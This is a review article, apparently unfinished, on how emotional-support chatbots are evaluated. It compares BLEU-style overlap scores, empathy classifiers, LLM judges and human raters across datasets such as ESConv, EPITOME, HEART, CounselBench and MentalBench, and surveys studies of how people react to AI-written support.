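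Strategy accuracy is the share of turns on which a chatbot picks the same ESC strategy as the human supporter. *PRCCF* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists results on ESConv that rise from 27.72% for a 2021 model to 40.72% for its own model. Always choosing "question" would be right about 21% of the time, based on the original dataset, so the newer systems have learned something about when supporters use each strategy. But a chatbot gets no credit for reflecting the user's feelings when the human supporter asked a question, even though either could be a good response.

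### Classifiers trained on empathy ratings

An empathy classifier can score a reply without a reference reply. Sharma and colleagues trained one on the EPITOME ratings. It takes a help-seeker's post and a reply, predicts the rating for each of EPITOME's three mechanisms, and marks the words that support each prediction. These predictions are closer to a measure of support quality than word overlap is, but the classifier has the same limits as EPITOME, which, for example, does not penalize endorsement.

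*Empathy Detection from Text, Audiovisual, Audio or Physiological Signals*, a 2023 systematic review, reports accuracies of 79.4% to 92.6% for these classifiers. Their F1 scores, which reflect both missed cases and false alarms, were only 62.6% to 74.5%. A later classifier by another group reached an accuracy of up to 95.3%, but its best F1 score was 62.7%. Accuracy, like percentage agreement between raters, can be high simply because most replies belong to one level.

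That later work also concluded that empathy classifiers probably rely on surface features of the text rather than the whole conversation. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) repeats the warning that such models tend to ignore what the help-seeker wrote. If so, a classifier might give "This must be terrifying" a 2 for interpretations even when the help-seeker had written about being bored.

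Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, retrained and tested the classifier. Its scores for emotional reactions differed by 3.1 to 4.8 standard deviations between language models' replies to emotional messages and their replies to factual questions. For interpretations, the gaps were only 0.62 and 0.67 for two of the models and zero for the third. On 617 test items, the classifier scored interpretations as 0 or 2 but never as 1, the middle level. It also did not reliably separate 16 pairs of replies that were equally warm but differed in how specifically they showed understanding. It processes only the first 64 tokens of a reply, so anything after that does not affect the score.

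Developers can also raise a classifier's score without making a visible improvement. Jisun altered the internal activity of the language model Qwen to make its replies more emotionally responsive, and the score for emotional reactions rose by 0.29 on the scale from 0 to 2. Six volunteers compared eight pairs of replies from before and after the change and showed no consistent preference. But they did little better than chance on practice pairs written to differ in warmth, so other readers might still notice a difference.

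### How ESConv's scores and users disagreed

In 2021, Liu and colleagues trained a small version of BlenderBot on ESConv in several ways and calculated automatic scores for each.

| Version | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-L | Extrema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training on the replies | 5.45 | 15.43 | 50.49 |
| Chooses a strategy, then writes a reply | 5.35 | 15.46 | 50.27 |
| Receives the human supporter's strategy | 6.31 | 17.90 | 51.65 |

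These scores showed no benefit from letting the chatbot choose a strategy. But when people talked to each of the first two versions, they preferred the one that chose its own strategy by 51 conversations to 34 overall (p < 0.1) and by 54 to 34 for comfort (p < 0.05). The rest of the 100 conversations were ties.

The conflict is modest, since a BLEU-2 difference of 0.10 means very little and the overall preference could still be due to chance. Even so, a developer who relied on BLEU-2 would have had no reason to keep the version that people found more comforting. Liu and colleagues explain convincingly that when a chatbot chooses a different strategy from the human, its reply is very different and so overlaps less with the human's, whether or not the choice was good.

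The same effect raised the third version's scores, because that version received information about the reference, which no chatbot has in a real conversation. The increase mainly shows that two replies share more words when they are of the same kind, although Liu and colleagues take it as evidence that strategies are useful.

The scores were also calculated from single replies within conversations between people, while the participants judged whole conversations that the chatbot had helped to shape.

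### Correlations with human ratings

A better test is to collect human ratings and automatic scores for many replies and calculate the correlation between them, which is 1 if both rank the replies identically, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if the rankings are opposite. Liu, Lowe and colleagues did this with 25 volunteers from a computer science department, who rated how appropriate replies were from 1 to 5. The replies came from Twitter conversations and a technical help forum for the Ubuntu operating system. The researchers excluded two volunteers whose ratings agreed poorly with the others'.

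On Twitter, BLEU-2 did best, with a correlation of 0.36. On Ubuntu, no score had a statistically significant correlation. Low agreement among the volunteers can't explain this, because the ratings of two randomly chosen halves of the group correlated at about 0.95.

Even the result for Twitter depended partly on trivial features. When Liu, Lowe and colleagues removed punctuation and very common words, BLEU-2's correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.20. Length also affected BLEU-1, which counts only single words. Its average was 0.17 for replies close to the reference in length and 0.10 for replies that differed more in length, while the average human rating hardly changed (2.66 and 2.57).

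Huang, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *GRADE*, repeated the test on three datasets, including EmpatheticDialogues. Eight to ten crowdworkers rated how coherent each reply was with the conversation. For EmpatheticDialogues, the average correlations of BLEU, ROUGE-L, METEOR and BERTScore with these ratings were all close to zero, although ROUGE-L's correlation was 0.17 for one chatbot's replies and −0.20 for another's. A trained score that Huang and colleagues proposed, which compares the reply with the conversation instead of a reference reply, had a higher correlation of 0.30. *Empathetic Response Generation with State Management*, a 2022 paper, describes BERTScore as correlating more strongly with human judgements. That was true for the small talk that Huang and colleagues tested, where BERTScore's correlation was 0.29 and BLEU's was 0.14, but on EmpatheticDialogues BERTScore's correlation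 was only 0.04.

A coherent reply isn't necessarily supportive, however. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *FEEL*, came closer to measuring support by having people compare the replies of seven chatbots on ten topics. The criteria were fluency, identifying the problem, empathy, suggestions and security. The researchers ranked the chatbots by wins and losses, then checked whether automatic scores produced the same ranking.

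| Test | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR | Embedding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness, Twitter (2016) | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.21 (Extrema) |
| Appropriateness, Ubuntu (2016) | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.09 (Extrema) |
| Coherence, EmpatheticDialogues (2020) | −0.03 | −0.02 | 0.07 | 0.04 (BERTScore) |
| Emotional support, ranking of seven chatbots (2024) | −0.08 | −0.20 | −0.03 | Not tested |

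The BLEU figures are for BLEU-2, except in 2020, when Huang and colleagues used BLEU-4 (sequences of up to four words). The 2020 figures also average two kinds of correlation, while the others are rank correlations.

None of the six overlap scores that Zhang and colleagues tested had the clearly positive correlation that a useful score should have. The negative values don't prove that overlap is a sign of bad support, because luck alone would often produce averages up to about 0.25 from zero if the ten topics were independent.

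### Why researchers still use these scores

Automatic scores cost almost nothing to calculate, always give the same result for the same text, and let researchers compare a new system with earlier ones without rerunning the earlier ones. The main table in *PRCCF* lists 15 systems published from 2020 to 2026, with the older figures copied from other papers.

Scores copied from other papers are less comparable than they look. Luo and colleagues give the strategy-choosing version of BlenderBot a BLEU-2 of 6.18, but its creators reported 5.35. That gap is eight times as large as the one between the first two versions in the 2021 experiment. Different software could explain it, or a different release of the data, since Luo and colleagues describe ESConv as having 1,300 conversations, not the original 1,053.

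The most misleading comparisons are between systems trained on ESConv and general chatbots. Luo and colleagues' system, built on the same small BlenderBot from 2021, has a BLEU-2 of 10.71, against 4.53 for ChatGPT. They conclude that general language models are less effective at recognising detailed emotional needs, but a simpler explanation is that their system has learned to write like ESConv's supporters. MISC, another chatbot trained on ESConv, scores 7.31 in the same comparison. Yet the professional annotator in Zhao and colleagues' study preferred ChatGPT to MISC overall, though not for empathy.

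Training a model on the references can greatly affect its score. *Emotional Support with LLM-based Empathetic Dialogue Generation* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry in a 2025 emotional support contest at NLPCC, a conference on language processing. Training on the contest's conversations raised the large model's BLEU-4 from 0.93 to as much as 7.94. Extrema rose only from 94.2 to 96.2, which leaves little room to tell good replies from bad ones.

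The contest also included a quality score from GPT-4. To save money, Wang and colleagues gave every version the same default GPT-4 score when choosing between them, so only the wording scores distinguished them. In the final test, the entry with the lower BLEU-4 (6.25 against 7.43) got the higher GPT-4 score (87.20 against 85.17), but two entries are too few to establish a pattern.

Imitating the reference replies is of limited use because they are not reliably good. In one ESConv conversation that Luo and colleagues reproduce, a person whose wife is already out of work fears losing their job and their home. The human supporter replies, "Did you try searching for new jobs?" A chatbot that acknowledged the fear would score lower because its wording would overlap less with this reply. *HEART* also ranked ESConv's original replies low, which suggests that this is not an isolated case.

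The scores are still useful for narrower purposes. A sudden rise in perplexity or fall in Distinct-n can warn a developer that training has gone wrong. Large differences in overlap between similar systems trained on the same data may also be informative. Luo and colleagues' system had a higher BLEU-2 than two close competitors, and people preferred it to both, by 57 to 37 and 51 to 37. But the evidence that it gave better support comes from those preferences. Some newer papers, such as *FiSMiness* (2025), report BLEU-2 and ROUGE-L alongside ratings from people and an LLM judge, so readers can see whether the measures agree.

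## Language models as judges compared with human raters

An LLM judge scores the conversation directly, so it needs no reference reply and can score good support highly however it is worded. It is also cheap enough to run after every change to a chatbot. Its scores are useful only if they match those of people whose judgement we have reason to trust. Some studies have found that LLM judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. Others have found that LLM judges overrate chatbots and miss advice that clinicians consider harmful.

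### How an LLM judge works

Kumar and colleagues begin the prompt for their LLM judge by telling the model that it is an expert in empathic communication. They then explain good listening through seven short exchanges with comments. In one exchange, a person says they feel detached from everything, and the supporter asks, "Do you feel like you're going through depression?" According to the comment, a yes-or-no question discourages the person from saying more. The rest of the prompt contains three examples with expert scores, the conversation to judge, and a question with its scale. The model must answer with only a number.

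The scored examples show how strict the judge should be, such as how much understanding a reply must show to earn a 4. Detailed scoring guidelines can also help. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes an experiment in which models rated the relationship between counsellor and client in 859 text sessions. Detailed guidelines raised the average correlation with human ratings by about 24%, although the best combination of model and prompt still reached only about 0.50.

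Some developers also ask the judge to reason step by step before it answers. Kumar and colleagues tried this with three models, measuring agreement between judge and experts by the median weighted kappa across 21 criteria. Reasoning raised the median from 0.40 to 0.47 for GPT-4o and from 0.52 to 0.57 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but lowered it from 0.53 to 0.48 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A judge can also choose between two conversations instead of scoring each one. In *ESC-Judge*, Madani and Srihari (2025) had two chatbots talk separately to the same simulated help-seeker. The judge, OpenAI's o1-mini, read both transcripts and the definition of one criterion, reasoned about them, and answered A, B or tie.

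LLM judges sometimes favour the first or the second text regardless of quality. Madani and Srihari therefore ran every comparison twice, swapping the order the second time. Suppose a woman says her sister has stopped answering her, and the judge compares a thoughtful reply, shown as A, with one that calls the sister cruel, shown as B. If the judge picks A both before and after the swap, it has chosen a different reply each time, so it was favouring the position. Madani and Srihari recorded a tie whenever the chosen reply changed after the swap.

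A model may also be biased towards text from its own family of models. One remedy is to use judges from several companies and exclude each from comparisons that involve its own family. *HEART* did this with judges from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, which left only Gemini to judge comparisons between GPT and Claude models.

Finally, Madani and Srihari combined the verdicts by counting a win as 1, a tie as ½ and a loss as 0, then averaging the three criteria for each stage of Hill's theory (exploration, insight and action). A chatbot that won on one exploration criterion, tied on another and lost on the third with one help-seeker would score (1 + ½ + 0) / 3 = ½ for exploration with that person. They then averaged each stage's scores over all the help-seekers, and the chatbot with more than ½ was better at that stage. They kept the stages separate, so a high action score could not make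 up for a low exploration score.

### From pairwise choices to a ranking

When there are many chatbots, the usual way to turn pairwise choices into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each chatbot i a strength θᵢ and assumes that the chance of i beating j depends only on their two strengths:

P(i beats j) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

A computer finds the strength scores for the chatbots that make the observed wins and losses most likely. Suppose chatbot A beats B in 75 of 100 comparisons, and B beats C in 75 of 100. The gap in strength is ln(75/25), or about 1.10, in both cases, so A is 2.20 ahead of C. The model predicts that A would beat C 90% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. This saves judges many comparisons, but it assumes that all the chatbots lie on a single scale of quality. If C gives excellent advice and A gives none, raters who care about advice may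 prefer C, which would make the prediction wrong.

Researchers often convert the strengths to numbers that look like chess ratings. HEART's formula is

rating = 1500 + 400 × (θᵢ − average θ) / ln 10

On this scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons. The scores are fitted to all the results at once, so unlike running Elo scores, they do not depend on the order of the comparisons.

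The formula can also be used to check a published ranking. GPT-5 leads HEART with 1,611.8 points, ahead of Polaris 4.0 with 1,604.0. A gap of 7.8 points means winning 51% of the time, which is practically a draw. The ratings also imply that GPT-5 would beat the lowest-ranked entry, the original replies from ESConv, 82% of the time. Yet its win rate against all opponents is 85.9%, and a chatbot's average win rate can't be higher than its win rate against its weakest opponent. The ratings and the win rates therefore probably come from different sets of verdicts, and the order of the models is more trustworthy than the distances between them.

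### Experts, crowdworkers and a model on 21 criteria

Kumar and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) made the most detailed comparison of language models and human raters as judges. They took 50 conversations from each of four datasets: EmpatheticDialogues, the Reddit part of EPITOME, Lend an Ear, and Perceived Empathy, in which people described a complicated personal situation and strangers wrote back. Each dataset has its own framework, and the four frameworks contain 21 questions in total. Three experts each answered every question that applied to each conversation, giving 1,050 answers per expert. The researchers compared these answers with 2,844 ratings by crowdworkers and with the answers of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

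The median weighted kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.60 between the language model judge and the experts. For crowdworkers and experts, the preprint gives a median of 0.33 in its results and 0.20 in its discussion. The 21 values it lists have a median of 0.33, so 0.20 seems to be a mistake.

The table shows 12 of the criteria. The "experts" column gives the median of the three pairs of experts, and the other two columns compare the judge and the crowdworkers with the median of the experts' scores.

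| Criterion | Experts | Judge | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explorations (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encouraging elaboration (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Practical advice (Perceived Empathy) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Unsolicited advice (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Shifting the focus to oneself (Lend an Ear) | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Making the person feel understood (Perceived Empathy) | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
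| Emotional reactions (EPITOME) | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Validating emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Paraphrasing to show understanding (Lend an Ear) | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Interpretations (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Dismissing emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Fluency (EmpatheticDialogues) | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

The experts and the language model judge both did well on criteria that can be checked by pointing to something in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice. It is harder to tell whether a reply shows understanding, because the rater has to consider what the supporter meant and how the other person would take it.

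The low figure for interpretations, however, comes from one expert, who agreed poorly with the other two (0.26 and 0.29) and apparently read the criterion differently. The other two agreed with each other fairly well (0.62). The median of three scores is usually close to the two that agree, which helps explain how the judge could match the experts' median better than the experts matched each other.

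The judge can fairly be described as nearly as reliable as an expert, but its kappa of 0.60, against 0.58 between experts, does not show that it is equally reliable. The judge was compared with the experts' combined view, which is easier to match than one person's, as with the judge in K-Bench. If kappa behaved like a correlation, a fourth expert who agreed with each of the others at 0.58 would agree with their combined view at roughly 0.68. The supplement to the preprint also gives lower figures for the same judge and type of prompt, with a median of 0.53. The reason is unclear, but those figures may compare the judge with individual experts.

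The judge agreed with the experts much more closely than the crowdworkers did, but it had advantages. Its prompt contained the researchers' explanation of good listening and three examples with the experts' scores, which the crowdworkers never saw. The experts were also authors of the paper, and one of them had trained with another. Only the crowdworkers who rated the EPITOME replies had substantial training, and they matched the experts better than the judge did on emotional reactions.

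Even so, some of the crowdworkers' ratings are hard to defend. Among the Lend an Ear conversations that the experts found dismissive, 48% had at least one crowdworker who saw validation or understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way. In an EPITOME conversation, a supporter asked a lonely person whether there was anyone they could reach out to. The crowdworker gave this the top score for exploration, while the experts called it weak because it sent the person elsewhere for support.

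Matthew Groh, one of the researchers, told Kellogg Insight in *Can AI Help Humans with Empathy?* (2026) that "LLMs as a judge are only as reliable as the framework is." The data mostly support this. The judge tended to agree more with the experts on criteria where the experts agreed more with one another (a correlation of 0.67 across the 21 criteria). The clearest exception is dismissing emotions, where the experts agreed moderately but the judge hardly matched them. GPT-4o and Claude did no better on this criterion, with or without step-by-step reasoning.

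Which criteria are easiest to judge may depend on the material. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*, an LLM judge rated utterances from therapy sessions. Its agreement with human raters was highest for interpretation (ICC 0.75) and exploration (0.73), and lowest for emotional reactions (0.60). Exploration was easy to judge in both studies, but interpretation was among the hardest criteria for Kumar and colleagues' experts. Definitions and material differ between studies, so a developer has to check each criterion again.

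### High agreement on pairwise choices

In HEART, language model judges and human raters chose between two possible replies in a support conversation. Its five criteria cover whether a reply sounds human, responds to feelings, fits the details of the situation, moves the conversation forward, and stays within the supporter's role. Across 1,125 comparisons, the judges agreed with people 78.7% of the time, and people agreed with each other 79.5% of the time. If everyone had to pick one of the two replies, these figures would correspond to kappas of about 0.57 and 0.59.

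Agreement fell to 61.3% when neither the five human raters nor the judges had a clear favourite. Some of this drop was inevitable, since there was little consensus to match. But when they disagreed, the judges were more likely than the raters to choose warm replies that would suit almost anyone, such as "I'm really sorry you're feeling this way. That sounds really tough." A judge might prefer that message to "What did she say when you told her you'd miss the wedding?", which shows more interest in what happened between the woman and her sister.

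Adding more judges might not correct this. Pairs of judges agreed with each other 85.9% of the time, more often than they agreed with people, so they seem to share some preferences that people do not have. When three judges choose the same generic reply, a majority vote makes their choice look more certain than it is.

The paper also contains contradictions that make the agreement harder to interpret. According to the main text, the human raters had no rubric, so any match with the judges would reflect a similar natural sense of good support. But according to the description of the procedure, the human raters used the HEART rubric, so shared instructions could explain part of the match. The methods also rule out ties, but in the results 17.4% of comparisons between human and model replies were ties.

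Hippocratic AI, which develops AI for healthcare conversations, led the work with researchers from three universities. Its own model, Polaris 4.0, ranks second overall and first on three of the five criteria. The paper presents Polaris 4.0 as uniquely suited to real-time voice conversations because it is both highly rated and fast. The company's stake in the result has little bearing on how often judges agree with people, but it is a reason to be careful with the ranking, since a company may unintentionally choose criteria that its own model has learned to meet.

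Madani and Srihari report that ESC-Judge matched two annotators with PhD-level training on 86% of decisions about exploration, 83% about insight and 85% about action. The annotators judged 100 pairs of conversations, but only 27 to 29 pairs remained for each stage after the criteria were combined and ties were discarded. For exploration, the judge agreed with the annotators on 24 of 28 pairs, so the true agreement rate could plausibly be from 69% to 94%.

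Discarding ties also removes the cases that were hardest to decide. A developer using the judge to compare two similar versions of a chatbot would have many such cases and should expect less reliable verdicts. Before Madani and Srihari combined the criteria, agreement was 88% for exploration, 73% for insight and 74% for action. On individual criteria, it ranged from 91% for empathic understanding to 58%, not much better than chance, for whether the chatbot had assessed the person's readiness for insight. The main results do not show how often the two annotators agreed with each other, so it is unclear whether people would have done better on that criterion.

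Half of the chatbot versions in the test had instructions based on Hill's theory, and these scored higher at every stage than the versions without instructions. This shows that the judge can detect whether a chatbot follows the theory behind the rubric. The test doesn't establish whether following the theory improves support, particularly because all the help-seekers were simulated.

### Generous scores and missed faults

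Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *CounselBench*. They took 100 questions from CounselChat, a public forum where therapists answer questions about problems such as depression, divorce and domestic violence. Each question had four answers, written by GPT-4, Llama 3.3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a therapist on the forum. The researchers hired 100 mental health professionals, who rated the answers without knowing where they came from. Five professionals rated each answer, highlighted the passages that supported their ratings and explained their reasons.

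The professionals agreed unusually well, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.72 and 0.83 on the five criteria that used a scale. One reason may be that the same five people rated all four answers to a question and the answers differed a lot. Llama's answers averaged 4.29 out of 5 for overall quality, GPT-4's 3.28, Gemini's 3.26 and the therapists' 2.60. The professionals also flagged 14% of Llama's answers for medical advice that only a licensed professional should give, compared with 7% of GPT-4's and 17% of the therapists'.

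Li and colleagues then gave the same answers and criteria to nine LLM judges. Most gave higher scores than the professionals did. The judges often rated the models' answers as perfectly or almost perfectly accurate, and they all gave every source the lowest score for toxicity, which here includes dismissive or stigmatising language. When asked to point out the problematic sentences, most judges found none of the toxic or inaccurate ones that at least two professionals had highlighted. Some found a limited share of the medical advice.

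Li and colleagues also argue that the judges ranked the models wrongly, because every judge put Gemini above GPT-4, though they note that GPT-5 was an exception whose ranking was similar to the professionals'. The order of Gemini and GPT-4 is weak evidence, since the professionals' averages for the two differed by only 0.02 points. The missed sentences are a more serious problem than this difference in order.

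Another test covered six specific faults, including recommending a medication, speculating about symptoms and sounding apathetic. Ten clinicians wrote 120 questions, each likely to provoke one of these faults. Nine models answered them, and five other professionals marked whether each of the 1,080 answers had the fault. Eight LLM judges then marked the same answers, given definitions and an example. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest F1 score, 0.50, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest accuracy, 74%.

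The accuracy and F1 score are both less impressive than they look. Averaging the published rates suggests that about 26% of the answers had the targeted fault, so a program that never reported a fault would also be right 74% of the time. A program that reported a fault in every answer would have an F1 score of about 0.42. However, the professionals may have made some of the errors. Each answer had only one human verdict, and people may reasonably disagree about whether suggesting mindfulness exercises counts as a fault.

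In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) found that the reliability of LLM judges varied with the attribute being judged. Their benchmark, MentalBench, includes 1,000 conversations in which a person describes a problem and receives ten alternative replies, one from a human source and nine from language models. Three experts with psychiatric training and four LLM judges scored the replies from 1 to 5 on seven attributes.

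The table gives the range across the four judges. The ICC for agreement is lower when one rater is stricter than another by a constant amount, while the ICC for consistency is unaffected. The last column is the judge's average score minus the experts' average.

| Attribute | ICC, consistency | ICC, agreement | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.48 to 0.84 | +0.25 to +0.77 |
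| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.68 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 |
| Helpfulness | 0.73 to 0.90 | 0.39 to 0.74 | +0.43 to +0.75 |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.29 to 0.50 | +0.58 to +0.82 |
| Understanding | 0.36 to 0.87 | 0.18 to 0.81 | +0.03 to +0.40 |
| Relevance | 0.31 to 0.73 | 0.14 to 0.74 | +0.05 to +0.43 |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.60 | +0.12 to +0.25 |

The judges were most reliable on guidance and informativeness, which fits Kumar and colleagues' finding that advice is easy to recognise. They ranked the models on empathy much as the experts did but scored them far higher, by as much as 0.82 points in GPT-4o's case. They did poorly on safety, even at ranking the models.

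These figures describe how well judges compare whole models, because Badawi and colleagues averaged each model's scores over all 1,000 conversations before calculating the ICC. Averaging removes most of the noise in individual scores, so a judge with an ICC of 0.9 could still be unreliable when scoring a single reply. The results are also imprecise because each calculation included only nine models. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ICC of 0.69 for safety has a confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.96.

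The judges could have low ICCs for safety even if they can recognise danger. The experts' average safety scores for the nine models ranged from 4.46 to 4.96, compared with 3.07 to 4.51 for guidance. When models differ so little in safety, even small errors can change their order. A high ICC would not have been very reassuring either, because a judge could miss a rare dangerous reply without any visible effect on its reliability. One dangerous reply in 1,000 would lower a model's average by at most 0.004 points.

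The human ratings may also be less reliable than the size of the benchmark suggests. Reviewing a conversation and its ten replies took 5 to 10 minutes, or 4 to 9 seconds for each of the 70 scores. Raters could probably notice in that time whether a reply gives useful guidance, but they had little time to consider what might go wrong if someone followed it.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict comes from differences in the material. HEART's developers removed explicit plans for self-harm and chose moments that did not require clinical expertise, so their judges had few chances to miss a serious danger. Li and colleagues looked for errors that take clinical training to notice. A judge could do well at recognising a warm, relevant reply to the woman and still miss the error when a chatbot tells someone which antidepressant to take.

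It also matters who wrote the replies, and in all 200 conversations that Kumar and colleagues used, the supporter was a person. People's replies vary from thoughtful to careless, and some consist of little more than "I understand". Replies from language models are more uniformly fluent and polite, so their faults are harder to see. A judge that can tell a good human listener from a bad one may still be unable to find the weak point in a polished chatbot reply, which is what developers mostly want it to do.

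Differences in scoring method explain the conflicting findings on generosity. A judge that adds half a point to every reply will still pick the right winner in a pairwise comparison, because the addition cancels out. This is why the same judges can look reliable on empathy in one column of the MentalBench table and unreliable in the next. The bias matters when a developer sets a threshold, such as releasing a chatbot only if its empathy score averages at least 4.5. Kumar and colleagues used individual scores and still found good agreement, possibly because they gave the judge scored examples that showed how strict the experts were. This kind of calibration can correct a constant bias, but it cannot make a judge detect faults that it overlooks.

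Rare faults have little influence on overall agreement. Kumar and colleagues' main figure is the median kappa across 21 criteria, so it would be the same if the kappa for dismissing emotions were zero. Similarly, a judge could fail completely on a type of error that occurs in 1% of comparisons and still reach the 78.7% agreement reported in HEART. To find out whether a judge detects dangerous replies, researchers have to collect enough of them and report what share it detects and how often it wrongly flags safe replies.

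Finally, a judge's agreement with human raters depends on who the raters are. When rating how far a reply would make someone feel understood, Kumar and colleagues' judge had a kappa of 0.53 with the experts but only 0.06 with the crowdworkers, for the same replies. If the researchers had recruited only crowdworkers, they would have concluded that LLM judges are almost useless for this question. Clinicians also differ from one another. A judge that matched one of Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists on boundaries would have agreed poorly with another.

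The judges' age may also matter, since most were models from 2024 or 2025 and newer models are considerably more capable. GPT-5 ranked the sources in CounselBench better than the other judges did, but its F1 score on the six specific faults was 0.49, the same as the older GPT-4.1's. A more capable model is therefore not automatically a better judge of safety.

### Whose judgement should be the standard

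Kumar and colleagues treat agreement with experts as the main test of a language model judge, but experts matched help-seekers' own ratings less closely than crowdworkers did (median kappa 0.11 against 0.33). These figures come from six questions about how reading the reply would make the help-seeker feel, such as validated or cared for, so the help-seeker's own answer is the closest available to a correct one.

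Part of the gap may reflect how strictly each group scored. Help-seekers mostly gave scores of 5, 6 or 7 out of 7, and experts might have ranked the replies in much the same order but scored them all lower. Comparing the rankings would test this. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* found that participants reliably recognised replies that met expert criteria as expressing more empathy, which suggests that expert and lay opinions may be closer than the kappas indicate.

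Kumar and colleagues compared help-seekers' answers with those of experts and crowdworkers, but not with the LLM judge's. On these six questions, the judge's kappa with the experts was between 0.45 and 0.63, so it may well share the experts' difficulty in predicting what help-seekers feel. A developer who wants to know whether users feel understood should ask them, or at least test the judge against users' answers before relying on it.

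Help-seekers' ratings are not the right standard for every criterion. Someone who knows the technique of paraphrasing can tell from the transcript whether a supporter paraphrased what the person said. A person in distress may be grateful for medication advice that a psychiatrist would consider dangerous. Lay raters also tend to overlook endorsement, so a judge that imitated them perfectly would overlook it too, and would probably approve of telling the woman that her sister is cruel.

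A single judge may therefore need to be compared with several groups of people. A developer could compare its scores for comfort with help-seekers' ratings, its scores for listening technique with trained raters' scores, and its warnings about risk with clinicians' judgments, and report alongside each result how well the people in that group agree with one another. The developer has to repeat these comparisons whenever the judge's underlying model or prompt changes. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, asking GPT-4o to reason first lowered its agreement with the experts on unsolicited advice from 0.51 to 0.27, even though its median agreement across all the criteria rose.

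## Studies of what people prefer in a reply and whether it helps them

Scores from experts and LLM judges are often predictions of how a reply will affect someone. Researchers can test these predictions by asking people how a reply makes them feel, or by following users for weeks to see whether they get better. Replies that people like have not always helped them.

### Comparing human and chatbot replies without labels

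Psychologists at Manchester and Durham compared comforting messages written by people with messages by three 2024 models, ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their paper in the journal *Emotion* covers five studies with 1,233 participants, who were not told who had written the messages. The studies used everyday situations, such as missing a promotion or coming home to an untidy shared house. The University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026) reports that participants found the chatbots' messages more supportive than people's in situations involving anger or fear, and that both kinds of message worked equally well for sadness.

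The researchers then looked for the reason for the chatbots' advantage. Adding or removing a sentence that acknowledged the person's feelings made no difference to how helpful a message was. Specific suggestions, such as a breathing technique or a step-by-step way of rethinking the situation, made people feel better whoever had written them. *A Digital Shoulder to Cry On*, a preprint that appears to describe four of the five studies, concludes that the chatbots' advantage may be limited to such suggestions. Its samples were modest, with 309 people in the main comparison, 196 in the test of acknowledging feelings and 188 in the test of suggestions.

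This conflicts with frameworks like EPITOME, which gives no credit for advice, and Lend an Ear, which counts unsolicited advice as a fault. The format probably explains part of the conflict, because a supporter who can send only one message can't ask questions first, and without a suggestion that message offers only sympathy. A breathing technique may also suit someone who is angry about an untidy kitchen better than it suits the woman whose sister has stopped answering her.

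Across four experiments, 550 participants rated the compassion of written replies to positive and negative situations (Live Science, *People find AI more compassionate than mental health experts, study finds*). They preferred ChatGPT's replies to those of ordinary people and trained crisis responders (University of Toronto, *ChatGPT perceived to be more empathetic than human crisis responders*). Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues suggest in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* that language models have learned a popular template for expressing empathy, which includes validating feelings and paraphrasing, and that they use it consistently.

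### What an AI label changes

Hiding the source lets researchers compare the wording alone, but people who use a chatbot usually know what it is. Anat Perry and colleagues measured the effect of that knowledge in nine studies with 6,282 participants. Participants described emotional situations and received AI-written replies, some labelled as human and some as AI. According to Neuroscience News' *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing*, they rated the human-labelled replies as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. They gave these replies lower ratings if they suspected that AI had helped write them. Participants still found the AI-labelled replies empathic, but they would wait longer for a reply from a person, according to Scimex's *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human*.

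A smaller experiment found no such penalty. Hu (2026), in *Emotional Support through AI*, had 279 people vent about their problems and told some of them that a human was helping to write the replies, although an AI wrote them all. Stress and loneliness fell by similar amounts in both groups. With about 140 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of less than a third of a standard deviation. Since both groups vented, the improvement may have come from putting the problem into words.

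Labeling a reply as coming from an AI can even help the person who receives it. In six studies with 3,341 participants, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) found that people worried less about being judged after support from an AI than after support from a person, and that this improved their well-being. The woman may find it easier to tell a chatbot than a friend that she put work before her sister's wedding.

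People's choices and ratings can also conflict. *The AI Empathy Paradox* describes four studies by Joshua Wenger and colleagues in which participants chose whether a human or ChatGPT would respond to them. They chose the human 57% to 62% of the time, but those who chose ChatGPT rated its reply as more empathic and felt more heard. *Do people want empathy from AI?* explains that participants rated a reply only from the source they had chosen, so the people who rated ChatGPT were those already most willing to accept its support. Its ratings might have been lower if all participants had rated it.

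### Endorsement that readers miss

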